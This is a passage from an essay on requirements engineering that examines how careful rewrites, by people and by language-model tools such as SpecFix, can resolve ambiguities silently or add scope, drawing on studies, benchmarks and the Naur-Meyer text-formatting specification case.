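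With the software engineers, asking about an ambiguity revealed something the customer knew but hadn't said in 75% of cases, and something neither party had thought of in 16%. With the domain experts, the figures were 84% and 12%. The engineers had mostly left out requirements (59% of ambiguities), while the experts had mostly left out facts about their field (61%). Unstated goals made up only 4% for the engineers and 8% for the experts, though Ferrari and colleagues suspect that a business analyst would have found more.

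These numbers are tentative because the researchers classified their own conversations while they were still developing the categories, and they warn readers not to generalise from the results. The method starts from remarks that struck the analyst as odd, so it misses anything that no remark hinted at and probably undercounts what nobody had thought of. It also fails when the analyst unknowingly settles on a wrong reading that fits everything else (unconscious disambiguation), because the analyst then has no reason to ask.

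Some stakeholders also withhold information on purpose. Martine Devos, replying to Johnson on the wiki, points out that users may not want to describe the informal workarounds they use alongside official procedures. An AI rewriter that knows only the official procedure could produce a requirement that managers approve but staff can't work with.

If the stakeholder knows the missing fact, showing them the rewrite gives them a chance to object. If nobody has thought of it, the stakeholder will approve the rewrite, and the gap will probably remain until someone tries the software. A language model might do better than either person, because its training data probably covers lift certification and it could raise the subject. That would help, as long as the model presents it as a question or a proposed addition and doesn't insert it into a sentence it was only supposed to tidy.

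### Change and who agreed to it

Goals also change, and a third of the NaPiRE companies put moving targets among their worst problems. The causes they gave included changing business needs (15% of the 61 causes reported), customers who don't know what they want (13%) and volatile industries (10%).

That third is a share of companies and doesn't measure how fast requirements change. To measure that, someone has to fix a dated baseline and count what people add, alter and delete afterwards. The count also depends on whether a reworded sentence is treated as a change. Counting every rewording gives a corrected comma the same weight as a halved safety margin, while excluding rewordings misses those that changed a requirement's meaning but passed as improvements in wording.

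Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, counted the inconsistencies that had built up in a set of documents containing 7,152 lines of instructions for a pipeline of AI agents that handles software tickets. Other AI agents audited the documents in nine rounds over about five weeks, with repairs between rounds, and found 51 inconsistencies, or about seven per thousand lines. Twelve were out-of-date references to the ticketing system. Fourteen involved more than one file. The counts by round were 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0. Calboreanu thinks the count rose in some rounds both because the search widened and because repairs created new inconsistencies.

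This evidence comes from one system, audited by its owner. It also captures only part of specification drift, the gradual separation of a written specification from the goal it was written to serve. The documents were consistent with each other in the ninth round, but they could all still have been wrong about what the owner wanted. A specification can also drift without being edited, because a requirement can become obsolete while its wording stays the same. Wnuk (2012), in a thesis on very large projects, treats obsolete requirements as a management problem alongside decisions about scope.

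A serious objection to counting change as damage is that people learn. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, criticise the idea that a good process can establish all the requirements early. They write that teams working on complicated or embedded systems, such as spacecraft, keep discovering requirements into deployment and beyond. Their study *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* looked at seven spacecraft whose onboard software requirements changed after launch because of anomalies in operation. Refusing to change a requirement after an anomaly, in order to stay faithful to the original text, would not help anyone.

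One of Ferrari's interviews shows a goal changing for the better within a few minutes. A physician wanted software to diagnose skin conditions, because general practitioners were sending too many patients to dermatologists. When asked for typical cases, he described doctors who had prescribed an antihistamine when they should have prescribed an antibiotic. Ferrari pointed out that this was a different problem. After hesitating for ten seconds, the physician said that the main aim was to help general practitioners recognise when a condition could be severe. He knowingly changed his own goal, though someone comparing the notes from before and after might report the change as a loss.

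So a difference between two versions doesn't show that anyone lost the goal. The better test is whether someone with the authority to accept the change did so knowing it was a change. They have to know, because a clinic manager who approves the text-message version as "improved wording" has accepted only the wording.

The test can be hard to apply. Devos asks whether "the user" is the manager or the people who deal with customers, and the two may want different things. A NaPiRE respondent complained that new stakeholders always turn up late in a project with new ideas. People with authority also approve bad changes, so their acceptance shows that a change wasn't accidental but doesn't prove it was wise. Their decision also doesn't help if the builder never hears of it, which can happen when a coding agent misses a change of mind.

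Anyone applying the test months later needs records. Requirements traceability is the ability to follow a requirement forwards into the design and code, and backwards to where it came from. Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein analysed traceability problems in 1994 and concluded that most of the trouble was in tracing backwards. Teams could often link a requirement to the code, but couldn't trace it to the people and discussions that had produced it.

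Suppose a programmer takes over the clinic's booking system a year later, and patients with landlines are complaining. The specification requires a text message within 15 minutes. Without any history, the programmer will assume the clinic chose this, perhaps for good reasons, and hesitate to change it. It would help to have a short record showing that the manager made the request to prevent wasted trips, and that a tool added the text message and the 15-minute limit without anyone at the clinic approving either. The programmer could then see which parts of the requirement came from the clinic and whom to contact.

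NaPiRE is only weak evidence that such records matter. Missing traceability was one of the 21 problems on the list, but it wasn't among the ten most cited. Perhaps most companies get by without traceability, or perhaps they report the effects of lacking it as other problems. For example, a team that can't find out why a requirement exists may just report it as incomplete or too abstract. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, so I would put less weight on the part of the prediction below that concerns records.

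The part of the prediction about unstated matters has better support but could still be false. It would fail if most unfaithful rewrites got explicit numbers and conditions wrong, as with the wrong limits in Lutz's study, because careful proofreading against the original would catch those errors. Testing it properly requires stakeholders or a record of what they wanted.

Prediction 2: rewriting errors will concentrate in what stakeholders never stated, and will be hard to detect later where nobody recorded reasons and sources.

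## A text-formatting specification rewritten between 1969 and 1985

Companies seldom publish a requirement alongside its later rewrites, so it is hard to see what each edit changed. But for one small programming exercise, the original and two careful rewrites are all in print.

*Programming by action clusters* (Naur, 1969) described a short text-formatting task and gave a program for it, with a proof that the program was correct. *Toward a theory of test data selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975) returned to the task to defend testing. Some computer scientists accepted only proofs and thought testing futile, because tests cover only a fraction of the possible cases. Goodenough and Gerhart answered them by finding errors in programs that had been published with proofs, including seven in Naur's, some minor and some serious. They blamed the errors partly on Naur's description of the task,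 so they wrote a more careful one, which they revised for a second version of their paper.

Ten years later, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer criticized the careful description in detail in his article "On Formalism in Specifications". In *Etapes sur le chemin du genie logiciel*, a thesis that includes the article, Meyer (1985) explains that he chose this example because, if any natural-language specification had ever been written with care, it was this one.

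### The task, done by hand

The program rearranges a text into lines. Naur gives three rules in about 60 words. Lines may break only where the original has a blank or a new-line character, each line is "filled as far as possible", and no line exceeds MAXPOS characters, where MAXPOS is a number fixed in advance.

If MAXPOS is 10 and the input is WHO WHAT WHEN, the first line holds WHO, a blank and WHAT, which make 8 characters. Another blank and WHEN would make 13, so WHEN goes on a new line. With a slash for the line break, the output is WHO WHAT / WHEN.

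But WHO / WHAT WHEN also takes two lines, and the second is only 9 characters long. Most people fill from the top without thinking about it, but the rule applies to *each* line, and WHAT can't be on both. Meyer uses this input to criticize Goodenough and Gerhart's wording, which asks for "as many words as possible" on each line, and Naur's wording has the same gap.

Naur's rules also don't determine an output for some ordinary inputs. If the input has four blanks between WHO and WHAT, a programmer who keeps them all gets 11 characters and has to break the line, while one who reduces them to a single blank gets 8 and doesn't need to. If the input contains EXTRAORDINARY, which has 13 letters, no output can satisfy the rules, because the word is too long for a line and may not be split.

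Goodenough and Gerhart filled both gaps, where a programmer working from Naur's text would have had to guess. In their version, the program reduces any run of blanks and new-lines to one character and exits with an error if a word is longer than MAXPOS.

### Seven kinds of fault

Goodenough and Gerhart's text is about 220 words long. Meyer checked it against seven kinds of fault that recur in industrial requirements documents, and found examples of six.

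| Fault | Meaning | Example in Goodenough and Gerhart's text |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Words that add no information about the problem | A word is a "nonempty sequence" of characters, while a break is a sequence of "one or more" |
| Silence | A feature of the problem that the text leaves out | A variable called Alarm must be TRUE after an error, but the text gives it no value otherwise |
| Overspecification | Details of a solution instead of the problem | The input must end with a special end-of-text character, ET |
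| Contradiction | Incompatible definitions of one feature | The input ends with ET, yet it may have a "trailing" break, which would also come at the end |
| Ambiguity | Wording with at least two readings | The output must be right up to "the point of an error", which could be the last acceptable letter or the end of the last acceptable word |
| Forward reference | Use of a term before its definition | Rule 1 uses "line", which rule 3 defines |
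| Wishful thinking | A feature that nobody could realistically check a solution against | None |

Meyer describes a variant of noise called remorse, in which the writer adds a restriction late, as if regretting the original definition. Goodenough and Gerhart mention the output text several times before adding "if any", and never explain when there would be no output.

Some of these complaints are pedantic, as Meyer partly admits, and at least one is doubtful. Meyer says the specification contradicts itself by describing the input first as a stream of characters and later as a sequence of words. A reader commenting on *On formalism in specifications*, a blog post about the article, objects that the input only "can be viewed" as words, which contradicts nothing. This objection seems right. Meyer has a stronger case against the next sentence of the specification, which requires the output to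 be the same sequence of words as the input. The words alone don't determine the output, because they don't record whether the text began or ended with a break.

The ET character does more harm. It is there because Algol 60, the language of the original program, could not detect the end of a file. The output has no ET, so a second program that also expected its input to end with one could not read it. Notkin (1999), in *CSE503*, a set of software engineering lecture notes, adds that the program could not even process its own output.

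The definition of a line is worse still. Goodenough and Gerhart define it in brackets in rule 3 as the text "between successive NL characters", where NL is the new-line character. The first line of a text has no NL before it and the last has none after it, so neither counts as a line, and the maximum length doesn't apply to them. If the program printed a text of any length without an NL, the output would contain no lines and so could not exceed the maximum line length.

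### Which faults the rewrite introduced

The uncertainty about which line to fill is the only fault that both affects what the program may output and clearly comes from Naur. Although Naur didn't define "line", readers would assume its ordinary meaning, which would have worked here, but Goodenough and Gerhart replaced that meaning with a wrong one.

Several of the new faults came from repairs. Naur had said nothing about overlong words, so Goodenough and Gerhart added an error exit. To explain it they introduced the variable Alarm, which then needed a value for cases without an error. They also had to specify how much output should appear before the exit, and their phrase "the point of an error" can be read in two ways. ET also came from a repair. Naur's program would loop forever unless the input contained an overlong word, and Goodenough and Gerhart wanted one that stopped. Meyer suggests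 that Naur's loop was defensible, because a program that feeds a printer can reasonably run forever, but that Naur should have mentioned it.

Counting faults would make the rewrite look worse than it is, because not knowing exactly where the output stops after an error is a smaller problem than having no rule for the error. An experienced programmer would also guess what Goodenough and Gerhart meant by a line. But Meyer worries about large documents that pass to people of varied backgrounds, who may guess differently.

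### Meyer's formal version

Meyer then wrote the specification in ordinary set notation. It defines a relation, goal(i, o), that holds when o is an acceptable output for input i. A relation can pair one input with several outputs, so Meyer could allow more than one right answer. It has three parts:

1. short_breaks(i, b) holds when b is the input with every run of break characters cut to one.
2. limited_length(b, c) holds when c is b with some blanks changed to new-lines or the reverse, and no line of c is longer than MAXPOS.
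3. FEWEST_LINES keeps, from all the texts c that the first two steps allow, those with the fewest new-line characters.

The second part needs the length of the longest line. Meyer first tries Goodenough and Gerhart's definition: start at each new-line character, measure the distance to the next one, and take the maximum. But a set of numbers has a maximum only if it has at least one member, and a text without new-lines gives an empty set. Anyone who checks that the maximum exists will discover that the definition fails. Meyer's replacement is the longest run of characters that contains no new-line:

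max_line_length(s) = max { j − i : 0 ≤ i ≤ j ≤ length(s), and s(k) ≠ new_line for every k from i+1 to j }

Setting i = j = 0 always contributes the value 0, so the set is never empty, even for an empty text. In English, the length rule is that any MAXPOS + 1 consecutive characters must include a new-line. This wording doesn't need a definition of "line".

Meyer also uses the formal version to show that an acceptable output exists exactly when the input has no unbroken run of more than MAXPOS non-break characters. The error for overlong words therefore follows from the limit on line length, which Goodenough and Gerhart had stated ten lines after describing the error.

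Meyer concludes that mathematical notation leads people to ask questions that prose lets them skip. His example is somewhat weak evidence for this, because he had already found the faulty definition by reading the English closely. Better evidence comes from the telecommunications company Nortel, where researchers built a formal model of some components that engineers had already inspected several times. According to *Formal Modeling in a Commercial Setting*, the modelling revealed that the specification gave no minimum or maximum length for passwords. The program had the same omission, and the tests missed it because they were based on the same incomplete specification. The researchers also estimated that reading the English and asking the engineers about it took as long as the formalising. So part of the benefit may come from having to read slowly and ask questions, which people could do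 without the mathematics.

### The new English text

Meyer and Schoeller's course slides, *Software Requirements Engineering* (2005), reproduce an English specification of about 130 words that Meyer derived from the formal one. It requires that the output differ from the input only in having a single break character wherever the input has one or more, that any MAXPOS + 1 consecutive characters include a new-line, and that the number of new-lines be minimal. If a word is too long, the program formats the text up to that word's MAXPOS-th letter and reports the error. With MAXPOS set to 10, WHO EXTRAORDINARY WHEN therefore gives WHO / EXTRAORDIN and an error report. This settles where the error occurs, though perhaps not everyone wants the output to include the first ten letters of a word that is too long.

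The three versions can now be compared on another short input, I AM A POET, which is 11 characters long. MAXPOS is still 10.

| Output | Naur, filling from the top | Goodenough and Gerhart, with "line" as they define it | Meyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I AM A / POET | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| I AM / A POET | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| I / AM A POET | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
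| I AM A POET (unbroken) | Not allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |

Goodenough and Gerhart's literal definition allows all four outputs, because none of them contains two new-lines with text between them. Meyer's version correctly excludes the output with no line break, but it allows two outputs that a typist would reject. In I AM / A POET, neither line is as full as it could be, since A would fit on the first line and AM on the second. If Naur meant that lines should be filled from the top, Meyer's rewrite weakens the requirement.

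The three rules don't state a purpose, so they don't show whether Naur meant to require the fewest lines. If the aim was to save paper, that condition is right and all three two-line outputs are equally good, but if the aim was an ordinary-looking paragraph, only the first will do. Meyer suspected that Goodenough and Gerhart had taken top-down filling for granted, and wrote that if so, they should have stated it. Formalising the task exposed the choice, but Meyer couldn't determine from it which option the author wanted.

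### Two documents that should agree

Meyer proposes keeping the English short and readable and leaving fine points and special cases to a formal specification beside it, rather than replacing English with mathematics.

Another reader of *On formalism in specifications* objects that many people given both documents will ignore the mathematics and work from the English, so it is dangerous to have two documents that should mean the same thing. In *Towards operational natural language*, Naumchev (2017) describes a tester working from a unit test and a developer working from a user story who disagree about a bug, with no clear rule for which document takes precedence. Naumchev proposes generating every document from one source, which keeps them consistent but also copies any misreading in the source into all of them.

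Meyer's own English and formal versions don't quite match, because the English text has a rule for overlong words and the 1985 formal version deliberately leaves out erroneous inputs. Larger collections have the same problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of programming problems stated both in English and in the formal language Lean, flagged 80 of 161 reference specifications as faulty, 21 of them for misinterpreting the English.

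A mismatch between two documents can also be useful, because it reveals a fault that would have gone unnoticed in a single document. But somebody has to compare the two and know whom to ask when they differ.

A program can match its specification exactly and still miss the goal. Notkin gives a formal condition for sorting a list A: whenever i < j, A[i] ≤ A[j]. A program that replaces the data with 1, 2, 3 and so on satisfies it. Le Charlier and Flener (1998) argue more generally that a specification has to connect the program, which is formal, to an informal purpose, and so can't itself be strictly formal.

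Meyer argues that English loses its main advantage, that people understand it, when a text becomes "ridiculously long" in an attempt to remove every silence and ambiguity. But Meyer's own English version is about twice as long as Naur's, and it needed most of the extra words to cover repeated blanks and overlong words. Goodenough and Gerhart's additions did harm where they brought in programming details or defined a word that readers already understood. So when a rewriter turns a two-line user story into a page, the added length doesn't show whether the rewrite improved or damaged it.

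This is only one exercise, and Meyer picked it because it illustrated the point well. It still shows that expert authors can add faults to a short text while revising it with great care, and those faults suggest what to look for in other rewrites.

The third prediction is that a careful rewrite will remove some faults and add others, and that making the text longer will not by itself bring it closer to the goal.

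## Readers who settle an ambiguity without noticing, and a tool that rewrites tasks to one reading

Goodenough and Gerhart probably never noticed that their rule for filling lines allowed two layouts. *Ambiguity in NL Requirements Documents* (Berry, 2007) calls this "subconscious ambiguation", because the writer doesn't know the text has a second reading.

*From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) describes unconscious disambiguation, in which a reader assumes that the first meaning that comes to mind is the only one. It cites Don Gause, who ranks this among the five most important sources of requirements failure.

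Gause and Gerald Weinberg give the example of a request for some way to protect "a small group of human beings from the hostile elements of their environment". An igloo, a Bavarian castle and a space station would all do this. The request leaves out the cost, the materials, the size and the kind of environment, and "small group" could mean 5 people or 100. An aerospace engineer might read it, start thinking about the air supply and never notice that there was anything to ask about.

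A single word can cause the same trouble. Berry and colleagues point out that "I only saw one movie today" strictly means that the speaker saw a film without hearing it, which is a reasonable thing to say after refusing to pay an airline for headphones. Nearly everyone understands it as "I saw only one movie", because English speakers tend to put "only" before the verb whatever it modifies. Suppose the clinic's manager writes:

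> The system shall only text patients on weekdays.

This probably means that no texts go out at weekends. But it could also mean that on weekdays the system sends texts and never emails, or that it texts patients and not their relatives. A rewriter who returns "The system shall not send text messages to patients on Saturdays or Sundays" has picked the most likely reading. If the manager was worried about relatives, the new sentence leaves out that concern, and nothing in it would prompt anyone to ask.

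Readers sometimes need domain knowledge to see another reading. In an example that Berry and colleagues take from David Parnas and others, pumps must shut off if the water level in a tank "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The level could mean the average over those four seconds, the median, the root mean square (an average that gives more weight to high values) or the minimum. The engineers assumed the minimum without noticing the alternatives. That reading is dangerous in a tank with large waves. If the surface swings between 99 and 107 metres every two seconds, the minimum over any four seconds is 99, so the pumps never stop, although the average is 103. All four readings give the same result on still water, so the engineers' choice rested on an unwritten domain assumption. Berry and colleagues admit that they also assumed the minimum and saw no ambiguity, because the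 text hadn't mentioned waves.

### Which ambiguities do harm

Most ambiguity does no damage because readers share enough context to reach the same reading. *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents* (Ribeiro, 2016) follows Chantree and colleagues in calling an ambiguity innocuous if context leaves one plausible reading and nocuous if it leaves more than one. A nocuous ambiguity may still do no harm if everyone happens to pick the reading the writer meant.

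In *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, De Bruijn and Dekkers (2010) studied the Dutch specification of a data-processing system that was cancelled after about 21 person-years of work and after testers had found over 100 blocking issues. In a sample of 102 requirements, a parsing program found an average of 33 grammatical structures per requirement. Even so, three professionals who compared their interpretations agreed on a single reading for 36 of the requirements.

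An ambiguity can be harmful even when readers agree on what the text means. One requirement called for an overview of old and new values "with difference percentages". All three professionals took this to mean the difference between old and new, shown as a percentage, and none asked what to divide by. A rise from 80 to 100 is 25% of the old value but 20% of the new one.

The contractor blamed the ambiguous specification for many of the system's problems. De Bruijn and Dekkers checked this claim on 40 of the 109 blocking or urgent issues that concerned requirements. They counted an issue only if the software met one valid reading of the requirement and the testers had rejected it based on another. Only one of the 40 qualified. It concerned a requirement for batch jobs to finish within a "reasonable time frame", and it took about 550 hours on a project that overran by 30,000 hours. The contractor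 had accepted 27 of the other issues as faulty implementation. De Bruijn and Dekkers looked further into 13 of these and found that nine had no requirement behind them. So missing requirements, the subject of the second prediction, did more damage here than ambiguous ones.

Ribeiro describes a similar study by Philippo, who traced only 3 of 100 defects in a successful project to ambiguity, all of them cheap to fix. Ribeiro objects that both studies sampled at random and could easily have missed a rare but expensive case. The objection is fair, although de Bruijn and Dekkers first read all 109 issues and deliberately included the five that looked most like ambiguity.

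Ribeiro instead searched three whole specifications for types of ambiguity that people tend not to notice, such as a misplaced "only" or an unclear "this". An average of one per 15 pages had survived every inspection. The chief requirements engineer on each project then reviewed the ones that seemed most likely to do harm. None had caused expensive damage, apparently because all the engineers had unconsciously settled on the same reading. Ribeiro concludes that not looking for them would have been cheapest on these projects.

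The results are less reassuring when people turn the text into something more precise. *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections* (Kamsties, Berry and Paech, 2001) reports experiments with students in Germany. Students who modelled the requirements in a specification language noticed only 9% of the ambiguities, though they interpreted 72% correctly. Inspection techniques designed to find ambiguities raised the share noticed to 18–25%. Kamsties and colleagues write that when a modeller misreads a sentence without noticing, the result is an "unambiguously wrong" requirement, and that the client's experts often can't read the formal version well enough to catch the error.

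These studies suggest that a rewriter who picks the natural reading will usually be right, but that any mistakes could be hard to catch after the rewrite. The contractor on the cancelled project knew from the start that the specification was unclear, and held workshops with the customer to clarify it. De Bruijn and Dekkers speculate, without testing it, that people ask questions about a document that looks poor but might have false confidence in one that looks good. A rewriter makes an unclear document look good, so people might not ask the questions that would reveal a wrong reading.

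They reworded five ambiguous requirements using published rules for avoiding ambiguity, which raised the average length from 25 words to 46. The professionals then found only one reading for each of four requirements. The fifth still contained a vague word, and removing it would have meant imposing a solution the customer hadn't asked for. Nobody asked the customer whether any of the new versions matched the intended meaning.

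Prediction 4: a rewriter will settle ambiguities without flagging them, and the clearer text will remove the cue that would have prompted a question.

### How SpecFix chooses a reading

According to Kamsties and colleagues, the most effective way to find ambiguities is to ask several stakeholders what a requirement means and compare their answers, but this costs too much for all but small sets of requirements. With a language model it is cheap to do something similar, because the same model can interpret a text twenty times in a few minutes. The tool SpecFix, which Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, built for short programming tasks, uses this idea to find ambiguities and then removes them without asking anyone. It works as follows:

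1. A model extracts any examples in the task description that pair an input with the right output.
2. The model writes 20 programs from the description.
3. The model also writes some test inputs. SpecFix runs every program on them and groups the programs that give identical outputs, so each group represents one reading of the task.
4. SpecFix calculates how divided the programs are (semantic entropy) and what share of the examples they pass on average (example consistency). If all the programs behave alike and pass every example, it leaves the description alone.
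5. Otherwise it chooses a reading. Of the groups that pass every example, it takes the largest. If no group does, it takes a program from the largest group and has the model repair it until it passes.
6. It shows the model the chosen and rejected programs with their outputs, and asks for a concise edit to the description that fits the chosen behaviour and excludes the rest.
7. It samples 20 new programs from the edited description and keeps the edit if the two measures have improved. It repeats the process up to three times.

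Semantic entropy is the sum of −p log p over all the groups, where p is the share of programs in a given group. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The entropy is zero when every program behaves the same way, and it rises as the programs split into more groups or more evenly sized ones.

Suppose the clinic's manager asks for a function that removes repeated bookings from a list, and a model writes ten programs, which split like this:

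| Programs | Reading | Result for the list Ali, Bo, Ali |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Keep the first copy of each repeated booking | Ali, Bo |
| 3 | Remove every booking that appears more than once | Bo |
| 1 | Keep the last copy of each repeated booking | Bo, Ali |

The entropy is −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), which is about 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33, or 1.3 bits.

If the task contains no examples, SpecFix edits the description to match the group of six, perhaps to "Remove repeated bookings, keeping the first copy of each." If all ten new programs follow it, the entropy drops to zero, which is a perfect score. Entropy measures only whether the programs agree with one another, not whether they do what the manager intended. Suppose the manager wanted Ali off the list altogether, because a receptionist rings anyone who has booked twice. Before the edit, a program written from the description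 had a three in ten chance of being right, and now it has none. A human programmer reading the original might also have asked which copy to keep, but the edit removes the reason to ask.

An example can prevent this. If the manager adds that the input Ali, Bo, Ali should give the output Bo, only the group of three passes, so SpecFix chooses it even though it is the minority. Example consistency then rises from 0.3 to 1 if the edit works. The example helps only if the readings give different outputs for it. If the manager instead adds that the input Ali, Bo should give the output Ali, Bo, all ten programs pass and SpecFix chooses the group of six again.

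### What SpecFix gained, and from which part

Jia and colleagues tested SpecFix with three models that are now old (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32b-Instruct) on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval+ (164 tasks) and MBPP+ (378 tasks). Each task's hidden tests stand in for the stakeholder because they determine which reading is right.

One of their cases contains the same ambiguity as the clinic's list. The task was to remove the connections that repeat in a graph, and an example showed that every copy should go. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 20 programs and all of them kept the first copy, although the example was right there in the task. The entropy was zero, so a tool that looked only for disagreement would have classed the task as unambiguous. This is close to unconscious disambiguation in a human reader, and sampling the same model again wouldn't have exposed it. SpecFix caught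 it because the programs failed the example, and it added the sentence "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input." All of DeepSeek's programs were then correct. (As printed, the algorithm keeps an edit only if both measures improve, which would rule out this one, since entropy can't fall below zero. Presumably one may improve while the other stays the same.)

On average, SpecFix edited 24% of the tasks. On those tasks, Pass@1, the chance that a generated program passes all the hidden tests, rose by 34% in relative terms, or about 15 percentage points. Over all the tasks, it rose by 4.3 points. Edits made with one model also helped the others, by 9.6% on average, so SpecFix was partly correcting the text and not just compensating for one model's quirks. Some edits didn't transfer, however. DeepSeek, for example, did slightly worse on HumanEval+ tasks edited with either of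 the other two models.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the examples. In a test with GPT-4o on HumanEval+, reducing entropy alone raised Pass@1 by 0.9%, improving example consistency alone raised it by 4.2%, and doing both raised it by 6.8%. Making the programs agree helped very little without the examples, which gave SpecFix some evidence of the behaviour the task's author wanted.

The results for individual edits are similar. GPT-4o edited 120 of the MBPP+ tasks. Averaged over three runs, its programs became less divided on about 103 of them, but more likely to be correct on only 31 and less likely on 17. Across all the models and both sets of tasks, about a third of the edits helped and about a tenth did harm. Anyone who measured only entropy would have counted the harmful edits as successes.

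In a test closer to everyday rewriting, Jia and colleagues also asked each model to judge whether a task was ambiguous and, if so, to rewrite it using the most likely reading. GPT-4o rewrote 83% of the MBPP+ tasks. Pass@1 fell for all three models on both sets of tasks, by up to 3 points. The drops are small, but their consistency is striking because the rewrites were meant to make the tasks clearer.

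The tasks suit SpecFix well, because all but 3 of the 542 include at least one example. The results are therefore weak evidence about requirements without examples, which include most of those a clinic manager would write. Acceptance criteria could serve as examples if the stakeholder wrote or checked them, but criteria that a model invented would probably just repeat its own reading of the requirement.

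SpecFix only partly supports the prediction. It replaces an ambiguous text with a clear one without flagging the choice, but it does detect the alternatives, at least when the programs disagree. In that case, it identifies the competing readings, counts them and finds an input that separates them, then leaves all of this out of the new description.

### Asking the stakeholder

That information would make a good question for the manager, such as "If Ali has booked twice and Bo once, who should be on the list?" The manager can answer it in a few seconds without knowing how to program. Tjong, Hartley and Berry likewise recommend that people who inspect a client's requirements ask the client about any ambiguity they detect.

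Asking questions has drawbacks too. Jia and colleagues tried a version of ClarifyGPT, an earlier tool that asks questions when a model's programs give different results. In their version, the model answered its own questions using the examples in the task. For a task that began "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels", the model asked five questions. Four were about points that made no difference to the programs, and its answer to the fifth was inconclusive. A person could have answered the fifth but might have lost patience with the other four.

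Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well coding agents ask clarifying questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from software jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and can ask any number of questions of a simulated client, a second model that has the full requirements. After the conversation, the agent works alone. In one run it builds the software, which must pass every acceptance test. In a separate run it answers questions about what the client wanted, so the researchers can tell a misunderstanding from a programming error.

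GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, with 67% of tasks passed and a score of 87.5% for understanding the requirements. The weakest results were 39% of tasks passed, by GLM-5.3 Flash, and 71.8% for understanding, by GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers gave these two models the same tasks under two other conditions as well:

| Tasks passed | No questions allowed | With questions | Full requirements given at the start |
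|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed between half and two-thirds of the gap. Some of that gain may come from mundane details, since the tests run the software in a fixed way and an agent that can't ask may have to guess the input and output formats. But both models' understanding scores also rose, by 30 and 38 points, so they learned more than how to satisfy the tests.

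Even when the simulated client had fully disclosed a requirement by the end of the conversation, the models sometimes misunderstood it. They got between 2.8% and 6.4% of these requirements wrong when questioned about them. A real client would also be harder to work with than the simulated one, which has every requirement from the start. In the original Upwork conversations, on average about 30% of the requirements missing from the first request came up only after the first quarter of the recorded exchange. An agent that asks all its questions at the beginning may be asking before the client has thought of the answers.

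*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) used smaller tasks and looked more closely at the questions. GPT-4o spoiled each of 750 programming problems in three ways, by removing the goal, by removing a technical condition, or by replacing a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up". Eleven agents then tried to recover the missing information in conversation. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing conditions, taking about 1.5 turns on average for each. CodeLlama-70B recovered 39%. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% but took 2.4 turns, often because it asked about one detail, waited for the answer and only then identified another.

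When the researchers tested GPT-4o on problems with and without the missing information, it solved 89% of the clarified versions and 9% of the ambiguous ones. This gap is weak evidence about everyday requests, because human reviewers had checked that nobody could solve the ambiguous versions without making assumptions.

Comparing the three types is more informative. GPT-4o solved 6.7% of the versions with vague terms and about 10% of each of the other two types. Vague terms were also the hardest for the eleven agents to clarify. Li, Wu and Chang suggest that agents can readily detect missing information but struggle to recognise that a word already in the text is too vague. If so, agents have the weakness that Gause described in people, since a vague word already seems to have a meaning and the reader sees nothing missing.

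Both benchmarks measure how well agents ask questions when told to. SWE-Clar's instructions require the agent to clarify critical details, and ClarEval's encourage it to ask. A model told to improve a requirement usually has no such instruction, and its user expects a finished sentence. The benchmarks show that current agents can get a good deal of missing information by asking, but they don't show how often a rewriter would stop to ask without being told to.

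## Language models that improve user stories and requirements against a quality checklist

The experiments on SpecFix and on clarifying questions used hidden tests or a simulated client in place of the stakeholder, so the researchers could tell when a model's interpretation was wrong. A company that uses a model to improve its requirements seldom has such a check and usually judges the new text against a quality checklist.

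*LLM-based agents for automating the enhancement of user story quality* (Zhang, Rayhan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial at Austrian Post with GPT-3.5 Turbo and a preview version of GPT-4, both now long out of date. One agent played a product owner, who decides what the product should do, and another played a requirements engineer, who looks after the quality of the text. They took turns improving user stories for an app that helps postal workers deliver parcels. Besides the stories, the agents received a description of the app's basic features and a statement of the product vision.

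In one story, a delivery person wants to connect a mobile device to a mobile printer by holding the device within about 2 cm of the printer. Logging in clears any old connections. If the device has no printer or more than one connected when something needs printing, the app prompts the person to hold the device to a printer.

Staff from six teams returned 12 questionnaires about this story, a second story and two rewrites of each. They found the originals ambiguous and short on detail, and they liked the rewrites better:

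| Average rating out of 5 | Original | GPT-3.5 rewrite | GPT-4 rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer story, overall satisfaction | 3.33 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Second story, overall satisfaction | 2.79 | 3.54 | 3.71 |
| Printer story, right size | not asked | 4.25 | 3.00 |
| Second story, right size | not asked | 4.00 | 3.17 |

Seven respondents chose the GPT-4 versions for the project, though six complained that the descriptions were too long. One developer said that the authentication process GPT-4 had added to the printer story "seems to be out of scope", and another made a similar comment.

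The original mentions logging in only as the moment when old connections disappear. The rewrite seems to have turned this detail into a feature to build. The extra documents didn't prevent the addition and may even have prompted it, since they cover the whole app. The rewrite also explained what happens when several printers are connected, which respondents had found unclear in the original and in the GPT-3.5 version. This matches the third prediction, that a careful rewrite will remove one fault and add another.

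Both rewrites of the printer story scored 4.00 for satisfaction, so the added authentication process does not show in the ratings. We know about it only because the questionnaire had room for comments.

### What the checklists leave out

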